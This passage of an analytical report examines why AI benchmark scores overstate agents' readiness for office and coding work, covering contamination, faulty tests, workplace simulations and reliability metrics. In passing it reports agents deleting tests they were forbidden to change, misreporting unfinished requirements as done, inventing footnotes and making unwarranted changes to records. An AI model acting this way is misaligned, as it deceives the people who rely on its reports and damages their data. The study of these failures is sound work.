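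If one laboratory had cheated much more than the others, its models should have ranked lower on Kagi's benchmark than on public ones. But the rankings would still be similar if every laboratory's public scores were inflated by about the same amount. Kagi's questions were also short puzzles, so a good result on them fits Valentine's complaint that models had improved at puzzles but not at his work.

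Outright misreporting seems to be rare. Epoch AI took eight scores that developers had published on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and compared them with scores from its own runs of the same models. For example, OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. The developers' scores were on average less than one percentage point higher than Epoch's, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But Epoch used the same questions as the developers, so a model that had memorised the answers would have done equally well in both.

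### Errors that make scores too low

Benchmarks also contain mistakes that lower models' scores. τ-bench tests whether an agent can handle customers' requests while following a company's rules. Researchers found faults in 24 of its 50 original airline tasks, and removing those tasks raised the agents' accuracy.

In its February audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. One hidden test fails any solution that does not include a function named get_annotation, although the task description never mentions that name. Another task describes one bug, but its tests also check for fixes to two others.

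Contamination and bad tests interact. If those 82 tasks were truly impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. The best score in February was 80.9%, just under that limit. By June, Mythos 5 had reached 95.5%, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82. Some of this may be skill, since a strong model can sometimes guess a missing requirement from the style of the surrounding code. An obvious alternative is that it memorized the original fixes, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish skill from memory.

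OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its probes had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) then estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Meanwhile, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for not publishing, for either audit, which tasks it had judged to be broken. Other laboratories have continued to report both benchmarks. Anthropic did so in its release of Opus 4.7, with a footnote saying that its checks had flagged some of the problems as possibly memorised.

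In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, its mathematics benchmark, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure rose to 42% after people checked the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones. Scores rose for all models while the rankings stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Some correct solutions had been marked wrong because the reference answers were wrong.

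Neither case seems unusual. The newsletter The Agentic Analyst reviewed the 220 answer keys of a finance benchmark and judged that 75 would fail a correct answer, though this was one analyst's reading. Epoch began publishing reviews of other organisations' benchmarks in October. Mantell and Stewart report that in one batch, Epoch rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and could not reach a verdict on four more because they did not provide enough information.

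Audits may undercount the flaws that inflate scores, because many of them start from the tasks that models fail. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks it audited this way. Stanford HAI describes a statistical method that flags questions that unusually many models get wrong, and 84% of the flagged questions across nine benchmarks had real flaws. Starting from failures is an efficient way to find correct answers marked wrong, but it is much less likely to find a question that every model passes for a bad reason.

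### How much of the gap is inflation

Models generally do well on exam questions they have not seen, which suggests that inflated scores are not the main cause of the gap between benchmark gains and reliable automation. All but 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are private. Digital Applied (2026) reports that every model scored below 2% when the benchmark launched in November 2024. By June 2026, Fable 5 had solved 88% of the hardest tier. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, which is a reason to be more careful with GPT-6 Astra's 98%. That access does not help explain the result for Fable 5, which Anthropic made.

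Video games provide a similar check for memorization. Slay the Spire, a card-based strategy game, is nearly ten years old, so models' training data includes a great deal about it. In six months the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. Epoch therefore also tested models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting. Top human players win about 95%, but 35% is still too high to be explained only by memorized strategy guides for the first game.

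Mathematics benchmarks can use questions that have no known answer. Epoch AI has assembled 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A model trained before then cannot have seen a solution, and a computer can check any proof the model writes.

Coding scores deserve more suspicion. Inflation probably explains part of the gap between the top scores on SWE-bench Pro and the much lower ones on the private company code that Specific Labs licensed. It is hard to say how much, because the models were different and the private tasks may be harder. A firm choosing a coding agent should give a trial on its own code much more weight than public scores.

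Even so, removing all the inflation from benchmark scores would not make the models better at office work. Their failures on Epoch's own tasks and on AutomationBench were observed directly and do not depend on exam scores. In mathematics, correcting the benchmark raised the scores, which slightly increased the contrast with office work. Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, said on Epoch AI's podcast that he was "pretty sure" that models with high scores on GPQA Diamond could also answer similar questions. Evidence from private tests supports him, but most office work does not consist of such questions.

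## What exam-style tasks leave out of real work

Models can answer hard questions they have never seen, so their exam scores measure a real ability, but the scores may still be a poor guide to office work. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what people take it to measure. Even a spelling test with no leaked answers or marking errors is a poor test of whether someone can edit a newspaper. Similarly, FrontierMath can be a valid measure of skill at closed mathematical problems even if a high score is weak evidence that a model could run an accounts department.

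### The IQ analogy

Valentine's comparison with Raven's matrices depends on two conditions. First, mental abilities are correlated in people, so someone who is good at visual puzzles also tends to have a larger vocabulary and to learn new work faster. Second, people were not designed to solve these puzzles, so a high score probably reflects a more general ability. The same score would mean less in someone who had practised similar puzzles every day for years.

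A model's score on exam-style problems may not reflect its other abilities. Developers can produce huge numbers of practice problems with checkable answers and train a model on them, which may raise its score on such problems much more than it improves its other abilities. A model that leads in one field can also trail in another. GPT-6 Astra, for example, set a record on Epoch's index for mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

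IQ tests leave out abilities that nearly all adults have, such as remembering what their manager told them this morning or noticing that a colleague never replied, because testing these would hardly separate one candidate from another. An employer who relies on the score takes these abilities for granted. No one can assume the same of a model, which may solve research-level mathematics and still forget to follow up on an unanswered message.

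To find out whether exam scores mislead, testers have to add back the parts of work that exam questions leave out. A FrontierMath problem contains everything needed to solve it, has one correct answer and stays the same throughout. An employee often has to find the relevant information, work out unwritten requirements, resolve conflicting instructions from colleagues, follow the organisation's rules and adjust when circumstances change. Employers also expect people to improve with practice and to judge when their work is good enough.

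Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks benchmarks leave out these parts of real work because testers need to run them quickly, regularly and without human graders, which restricts benchmarks to clean tasks with a definite end. His main example is GDPval, on which models matched professionals while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Slow adoption could also explain the muted effects, so direct tests of the omitted parts of work are better evidence.

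Adding more professions to a benchmark does not necessarily make it more realistic, because a test could include a question for every occupation and still supply every necessary fact in the prompt. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps benchmark tasks to a US government database of occupations, and recommends more realistic tasks and finer grading as well as wider coverage. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) distinguishes technical from organisational difficulty, and classes a benchmark as organisational if the agent is in a workplace or deals with other people or agents whose roles, decisions, information or interests matter.

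### SWE-CoWork

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested eleven models as programmers in a simulated engineering organisation. Each of the 101 assignments came from a different real software project, and in each the agent had 26 simulated colleagues with different responsibilities and limited knowledge.

SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a written description of the problem. In SWE-CoWork, the agent starts with a handoff note that averages a little over 200 words, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*. The agent can also consult a project board, documents, old chats and earlier code changes. The key requirements are typically spread across about six colleagues, and some of the evidence conflicts. The agent has eight hours to ask questions, resolve the contradictions, write and test the code, and leave a note about its work.

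The reference solutions for these assignments add an average of nearly 3,000 lines of production code across 60 files. Private tests check the new features, and an assignment counts as complete only if every test passes.

| Model | Tests of new features passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

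None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent its colleagues an average of zero messages and obtained about 2% of the requirements they held.

To see how much of the trouble came from finding information, Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start. The share of tests they passed rose by about 16 percentage points, to almost 79% for GPT-6 Astra, so missing information explains many of the failed tests. But neither model completed more assignments than before.

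The size of the assignments is probably part of the reason. With a full specification, each one resembles a much larger SWE-bench task, and the agent still has to keep track of everything it has to build. The strict scoring matters too, since one failed test fails the whole assignment. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar split in a test by the payments company Stripe, where coding agents averaged 78.1% on payment integrations but only 29.4% of runs passed every check.

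In the recorded runs, Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Exam questions cannot reveal this weakness, because they don't involve waiting for someone to reply.

Opus 5.5 also made mistakes implementing requirements it had learned. These mistakes accounted for 56% of the failed tests that could be traced to a particular requirement. In 49 runs it stopped before finishing the assignment, and 31% of the requirements it reported as finished failed their tests.

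A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, simulates the colleagues, and Cornelißen notes that the paper does not examine whether real colleagues would answer differently. A real colleague might remember the unanswered question and volunteer the information, or might be much harder to reach. The analysis of why runs failed is less certain than the scores because it covers only Opus 5.5 and relies on GPT-6 Astra to classify the behaviour. The completion figures come from running the code, so they don't depend on a model's classification.

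### Rules and interruptions

Results are more favourable for office work without programming. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 companies and gives an agent one nine-hour workday in each. The agent has nine business systems, 15 simulated colleagues and a company handbook, which runs to 29 documents according to EconoTimes. It must keep up with routine duties while advancing a cross-department project, some of which only its colleagues can complete. New events during the day may change what is urgent.

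Programs check the business outcomes, the timing and whether the agent did anything prohibited. A day counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and violates no prohibition. Wong also used expert review and checked that the days were solvable, so faulty tasks are less likely to explain the failures.

Fable 5.2 had the highest score, solving 39 of the 56 days (69.6%). Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31, and 13 of the 18 models solved at most 11 each (under 20%). Wong concludes that these agents still fall well short of the reliability that autonomous work requires. That seems right for a firm that wants to run an agent unsupervised, since even the best one failed on 17 days. But Fable 5.2's result is still striking, because a single missed duty or forbidden action was enough to fail a day.

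The best model in ORGWorld did much better than the best in SWE-CoWork, although both tests have simulated colleagues and all-or-nothing scoring. The most likely reason is the kind of work, since following procedures through a working day may be easier for a model than adding thousands of lines of code to an unfamiliar project. But different models led the two tests, so some of the difference may come from Fable 5.2 being a stronger agent.

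Agents can break an organisation's rules even when the rules are explicit. In SWE-CoWork, 94 assignments forbade changes to the existing tests, and in 15 of them agents changed or deleted test code anyway. Other rules are conventions that agents can learn only from a company's private code. Specific Labs deliberately included such conventions in Real-SWE. But Real-SWE has no matching tasks without them, so it is hard to say how much they contributed to the low scores.

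The effect of a colleague's changes is easier to isolate. *SWE-Touch* (Vaughan, 2026) tested nine models on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, once normally and once with a user making conflicting edits to the code while the model worked. The model had to notice the conflict and reconcile the two versions. The edits lowered scores by an average of 7.7 percentage points, but the drop varied widely. Opus 4.8 fell only from 85.2% to 83.3%, whereas Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 57.2% to 40.7%. MiniMax M2.7 dropped from third place to eighth.

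A buyer who looked only at the ordinary scores would have chosen MiniMax M2.7 over six of the other models, and could have regretted the choice on a team where people edit the same files. Conflicting edits hardly reduced the performance of the two best models, so such conflicts are not a major obstacle for every agent.

An agent that does well on one request at a time may do worse when it has many open at once and they depend on one another. In Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work*, three agent systems completed 16.7% of office tasks when they had 12 open and 8.7% when they had 46. Even the rate with 12 tasks was so low that these figures are a poor guide to what the leading agents can do now.

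Real companies are messier than most of these simulations. *WorkWorlds* (2026) criticises earlier workplace benchmarks for building companies out of only the systems and data that the tasks need. Those companies lack a history of past operations and employees who each see a different part of the business. SWE-CoWork partly addresses this with old chats and colleagues who know only their own area. But an agent in a real firm would also have to deal with years of abandoned projects and superseded policies, most of them irrelevant to its task.

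### Requirements nobody wrote down

An agent can also answer a client's question correctly but leave out something the client needed to know. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test with 50 simulated tax jobs and 1,789 files, includes a client called Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and plans to sell it. She asks whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax purposes.

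Under the usual US rule, sellers can exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax if they lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly concluded that Anna would meet the residence requirement on either sale date, but it did not mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027. If the sale fell through and finding another buyer took until the autumn, she could lose the tax break.

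The agent's answer to Anna's question would get full marks against an answer key, but as tax advice it omits the fact most likely to cost her money. Surge AI sells training data and expert labour to AI developers, so it benefits when they worry about such failures, but anyone can verify the example by checking the dates against the rule.

Cognition describes the same difficulty in programming. In its experience with Devin, its coding agent, people still have to step in partly because the agent struggles to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints and anticipate the long-term consequences of a change. This is an impression, not a measurement, but Cognition sells Devin and has little reason to exaggerate how often customers must intervene.

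Firms can avoid some of these failures by writing fuller instructions, as Cornelißen advises software product managers to do. But this takes time, and somebody has to know before the work begins which facts matter. Anna, for example, could not have asked about the deadline because she did not know it existed.

### Learning from earlier attempts

People who do the same job every week usually get better at it. An exam does not test whether a model improves in this way, because each question stands alone and the model normally starts afresh. An agent that misreads one supplier's invoices and has no way of learning will probably misread them again next month unless someone changes its instructions.

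Epoch AI tests this ability with EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play a complex board game called Earthborne Rangers and take notes. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that the game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it during training. It also requires very little spatial reasoning, because it consists almost entirely of cards. A model that plays badly at first therefore has plenty to learn, and its notes should help it in later games.

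Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that in July the leading models did not improve over 30 playthroughs of the game and scored far below expert humans.

*EBR-bench update*, by Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen, reports that by October GPT-6 Astra was getting a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The low scores from July are therefore out of date, at least for the game as Epoch first set it up; Epoch has since banned the card. Using the card was arguably just good play, since winning a card game often means finding the strongest card. But a model could find it by reading the rules carefully, without learning from previous games, so the perfect scores don't show that GPT-6 Astra improves with practice.

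### Judging whether the work is good enough

Ho's attempt to hand parts of his job to AI agents shows how hard it is to capture quality in an automatic score. In February 2026 he picked three tasks he expected to be difficult for AI, spent 30 to 60 minutes getting agents to try each one, and judged each result by whether he would use it.

One task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 adjustable parameters. Claude Code quickly produced a working site with graphs, but many of the site's predictions differed greatly from the official model's, and it lacked features such as a mode for comparing different settings. The site might have passed a test that checked only whether the page loaded and the controls worked.

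Another task was to write an article about how well forecasters had predicted AI progress. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 the data, the idea for the piece and earlier articles as examples of style. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions. Ho sent two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, and the revisions fixed some problems but created others. The final version was readable, but it had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. Because each error was minor, the article might still have scored respectably on a checklist.

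The remaining task was publishing a finished article, a job Ho considered boring that usually takes him about two hours. Claude, running in a browser, could not copy the text from Google Docs into Substack, a newsletter service. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

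Three tasks chosen by one person provide only anecdotal evidence, and Epoch AI has since moved on to the larger Epoch Automation Reports. Ho also used the agents as he would in a busy week, without working hard to get the best out of them. The publishing failure is probably the most outdated result, because agents have become much better at operating ordinary software. Ho gave a 10% chance that an agent would manage the publishing task by the end of 2026, and the same for the website task. He gave the article task only 5%, partly because writing quality is hard to measure and therefore hard for developers to improve.

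Research requires even more judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. An agent running on Opus 4.8 tried to answer each question and write a paper, with six days, $3,000 of model credit and extra computing power for experiments.

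The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the same questions, and the agent could not look up their findings. Ordinary peer review is a much weaker check. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

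Both papers failed clearly, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. They also proposed hypotheses much like the authors' early ideas, but they dropped promising ideas after small tests on poor data. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, even though they could see the balance and had been encouraged to use it.

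The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of rethinking the research. The AI reviews listed the fatal problems alongside many trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. A rubric that scores only whether an agent found the flaws would miss this failure.

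*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* is based on only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in OpenAI's own harness went wrong in similar ways, so the model and harness probably don't fully explain the failures. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on AI automating AI research, which could have influenced the study. They recruited collaborators with other views, who still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on their early conclusions.

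### What exam scores are still good for

A higher exam score is still some evidence that a model will be better at real work, so Valentine's argument needs a qualification. Fable 5.2 shares the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index and also leads ORGWorld. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 have the two best scores on both FrontierCode 2.0 and SWE-CoWork. In the test with conflicting edits, the two best models and the worst one kept their places. Models that are better at one task tend to be somewhat better at others, probably because a larger model or better training improves many abilities at once.

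A buyer can't tell from a ranking whether any of the models is good enough. GPT-6 Astra leads SWE-CoWork but completed only 8 of 101 assignments, and nobody could have inferred that from its 98% score on FrontierMath. Public scores can still help a firm choose three or four models for a trial.

The newest agents are also getting much better at realistic simulations. Besides Fable 5.2's result on ORGWorld, *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reports that Sai, an agent from Simular, completed 73% of tasks in a test of operating a computer. Cross concludes that an agent could handle roughly three-quarters of defined operational tasks without human intervention. This is the same mistake people make with exam scores, because the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are not a representative sample of any company's work.

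Progress on simulations is still better evidence than progress on exams, because an agent in a simulation has to find information and act on it over many steps. But developers can train models in simulated offices just as they can on mathematics problems. Fable 5.2 may have solved its 39 workdays because it is generally better at organising work, or partly because it was trained in similar environments. Unpublished research questions are harder to train for. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation on more papers with newer models, including Fable 5.

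## Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Fable 5.2 solved 39 of ORGWorld's 56 simulated workdays, or about 70%. An employer would also want to know whether it would solve the same 39 if it repeated all 56, which the success rate doesn't show. If it would, the firm could hand over those days and keep the other 17. If the successes fell on different days each time, someone would have to check all 56.

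### Three ways to count successes

Suppose testers run an agent n times on a task and it succeeds s times. To get the three measures of success, they average these quantities over all the tasks:

- pass@1 = s / n
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k) (at least one success in k attempts)
- pass^k = (s / n)^k (k successes in k attempts)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction in the pass@k formula is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n the testers ran, all failed.

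For k = 1 the three measures are identical. As k grows, pass@k tends to rise and pass^k tends to fall, by amounts that depend on how the successes are spread across tasks. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. In 20 attempts it will almost certainly solve each task at least once, but the chance that it solves a given task all 20 times is about one in a million. The second solves half the tasks every time and the other half never, so its pass@20 and pass^20 are both 50%. The first model has a much higher pass@20, but a firm could not rely on it to do any of the tasks unsupervised.

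pass@k is still the right measure when something can cheaply pick out the successful attempt. A mathematician can run a model 20 times and keep the one proof that a computer accepts. A firm can't do the same with refunds, because the customer has the money before anyone compares the attempts.

### 507 business tasks, 20 attempts each

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on business tasks. They built Thinkingbox, a simulated workplace where an agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and operates the company's systems. The 507 tasks come from retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at a digital bank and a consulting firm. In one kind of task, an employee wants access to an internal application, and the agent has to check the person's role, existing access and approvals before granting it.

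A program then compares the final database with the correct one. An attempt fails if the model missed a change, entered a wrong value or made an unnecessary change. Each model attempted every task 20 times, starting from the original database each time.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass@1, 66.50%, but its pass^20 was 47.53%. The gap was much larger for Kimi-K3, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download), which had a pass@1 of 57.37% and a pass^20 of 17.60%. Yet Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20 of all 18 models.

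If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of solving every task on each attempt, its pass^20 would be 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%. The real figure is much higher because Opus 5 solved 241 tasks on all 20 attempts. It never solved 106 others and had mixed results on the remaining 160.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks never solved | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
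| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 31 | 408 | 68 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than one percentage point apart on pass@1, so a buyer who saw only that score would treat them as equals. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt for more than three times as many tasks as Kimi-K3, which succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for four-fifths of the tasks.

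The pass^20 figures are slightly high for most models because the formula counts a task solved on 19 of 20 attempts as 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of a task. Counting only tasks solved on all 20 attempts gives 45.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 13.4% for Kimi-K3. The published figure for Opus 5 already matches its share of such tasks, so its lead is slightly larger than the column shows.

Some of the inconsistency may come from the simulated customers, who phrase their replies differently on each attempt and occasionally make things up. An automatic audit flagged 6.3% of their messages as contradictory or unsupported, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they examined. In other ways these customers are easier to deal with than real ones, since they stay cooperative and never change their minds. On 477 of the tasks, the program doesn't check what the agent tells the customer, so an agent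 that makes the right change can pass even if it describes the change wrongly.

### Why a firm needs to know which tasks are which

A firm that tries each task once before automating it can badly misjudge an erratic model. Suppose the firm tries all 507 tasks with Kimi-K3 and automates the ones the model passes. On average, Kimi-K3 would pass about 291, but it succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 68. Roughly three-quarters of the automated tasks would be ones it failed at least once in those 20 attempts. With GPT-6 Astra, the share would be a little over one-fifth.

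After repeated trials, the firm can automate the tasks that the agent always solves and inspect a sample of the results. It can leave the tasks that the agent never solves with its staff, or ask engineers to investigate the failures, which are easier to study because they happen every time. Many of these failures are probably fixable. Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 tasks at least once, so at least 75 of the 106 tasks that Opus 5 never solved are solvable.

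Tasks that a model gets right only some of the time are the expensive ones. Nothing identifies the wrong results in advance, so someone has to check every result, including the correct ones.

A perfect record doesn't prove that an agent will always succeed. An agent with a 95% success rate on a task will succeed 20 times in a row about 36% of the time. Whether 95% is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. Real requests also rarely repeat exactly, so a firm has to judge which kinds of task an agent can do reliably, and it may have to judge again when it changes models. Opus 5 solved 80.7% of attempts in retail but only 50.0% in hotel bookings, where GPT-5.4 solved 68.1%.

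Running the agent several times and keeping the best result would not solve the problem for most of these tasks. Li and colleagues examined nearly 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed something in the company's records, ended the conversation normally and received no error message at the last step. A manager would have seen no sign of trouble. In 43%, the agent had made a change it should not have made, and in a real company a second attempt would start from those altered records.

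### Four dimensions of reliability

An agent can also be unreliable in ways that repeating the same request will not reveal. In aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, engineers want to know how often a system works, but also whether it behaves the same way each time, copes with abnormal conditions, fails in expected ways and does limited damage when it fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) turned these concerns into four dimensions and 12 metrics.

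| Dimension | What the metrics compare | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, steps and costs across repeated runs | The agent approves a refund on three attempts and denies it on two |
| Robustness | Accuracy with and without tool faults, changed data formats or reworded requests | The agent understands "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan" |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success | The agent is just as confident when it is wrong |
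| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | The agent charges a customer the wrong amount |

The main consistency metric, outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of an agent's attempts at a task that succeed. On a single task, an agent that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores only 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

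An agent that always fails also gets a consistency score of 1. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to separate consistency from ability, but this makes it useless on its own. In Thinkingbox, MiniMax-M2.5 failed 504 of the 507 tasks on every attempt, which would make it almost perfectly consistent.

Predictability has two main parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor choose which results to check. Discrimination is therefore more valuable to a firm with limited time for checking.

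The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide rare disasters. If safety were averaged in, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and deletes a customer database the other 1% would get an excellent score.

### Two years of small gains

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The second benchmark consisted of the 26 airline tasks left in τ-bench after faulty ones were removed. Each agent attempted every task five times. They also reworded each request in five ways, changed the format of the data and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

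Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, possibly because τ-bench's customer service tasks follow a set procedure, while GAIA's open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways.

Outcome consistency stayed low, even for the best models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and their use of computing power varied widely. Part of this variation comes from randomness in how a language model picks its words. Rabanser and colleagues turned this randomness off where the developer allowed it, but the results still varied. They attribute the remaining variation to tiny differences in calculation, such as rounding, that depend on how busy the servers are.

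Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and may use a different one each time. The metric may also explain this, since a weak model can score high on consistency by failing the same tasks every time.

Oddly, most models in the robustness tests coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many lost accuracy when the same request was worded differently. For a business, this sensitivity to wording is the more worrying weakness, because customers reword their requests all the time and databases change format only occasionally.

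Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Recent models broke far fewer rules. Most of the remaining violations were mild, and the most common kind was a wrong charge or refund.

These findings come from only two benchmarks, one of them tiny, with a single harness for each, and a language model judged the rule-breaking. Switching off randomness and using few runs may both make agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. For example, an agent that succeeds exactly half the time has a true outcome consistency of 0, but would score 0.2 on average over five attempts. Both biases would raise the scores, so they can't explain why the scores were low. The study's age is a larger problem, because several generations of models have followed the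 newest ones it tested, which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

### Everyday requests and strict grading

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in November. Its 100 tasks are based on more than 10 million requests that people made to personal assistants, such as planning a trip or replying to a clinic. The typical task comes with nearly 200 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. The study ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each combination, 53,100 runs in total.

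GPT-6 Astra did best, with a pass@1 of 62.5%. It solved 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% in all three. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, describes this as a score of 75% that dropped to 49% when the testers repeated the test two more times. But the 75% already allows three attempts at each task, so this description makes a single attempt look more dependable than it is.

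Changing the harness or increasing reasoning effort had little effect on scores overall. The average pass rate ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses, although some models did much worse in one of them. The three leading models scored 3 to 4 percentage points higher at the highest reasoning effort than at the lowest.

Many of the failures were small. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that four friends can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that determined the budget and timing. One restaurant is listed online as open that evening, but an email shows that it has a private booking. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. In 331 attempts, the agent failed only because it did not name the required files.

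The user had asked for those files, so the grading is defensible, but most people would still have had a good dinner. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria about naming sources and spotting outdated information, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 74.7%, and that of Meta's Muse Wonder Full rose from 47.4% to 64.9%. A firm that needs a record of how each decision was made should use the stricter scores. But spotting outdated information matters to almost everyone, so the looser scores are too high.

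The language model that graded 90 of the tasks was another source of inconsistency. People who checked a sample of its decisions confirmed 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. In a separate check, the model graded 40 pieces of work repeatedly, and 6 of them received both a pass and a fail. An agent needs three passes in a row to count towards pass^3, so an erratic grader makes the agent look less reliable than it is.

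Koc and colleagues also found that 15.7% of attempts failed at least one safety criterion. The rate was 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. About one in ten attempts that met every correctness criterion still failed on safety.

"Safety" covers very different kinds of failure. Among the tasks chosen for public release, agents most often failed a criterion that required a plan for collecting a child from school. They failed it in 79.5% of attempts, but an answer that didn't mention the school run counted as a failure. In a task about freight bills, 40.3% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. A business would care much more about the freight bills, but the overall figure of 15.7% weights both kinds of failure equally.

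Omissions seem to be common. Rubio-Licht reports that missing information accounted for 51% of failures, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected the information but left it out. This fits the broader pattern of models that can do a task but don't do it every time.

### Easy questions

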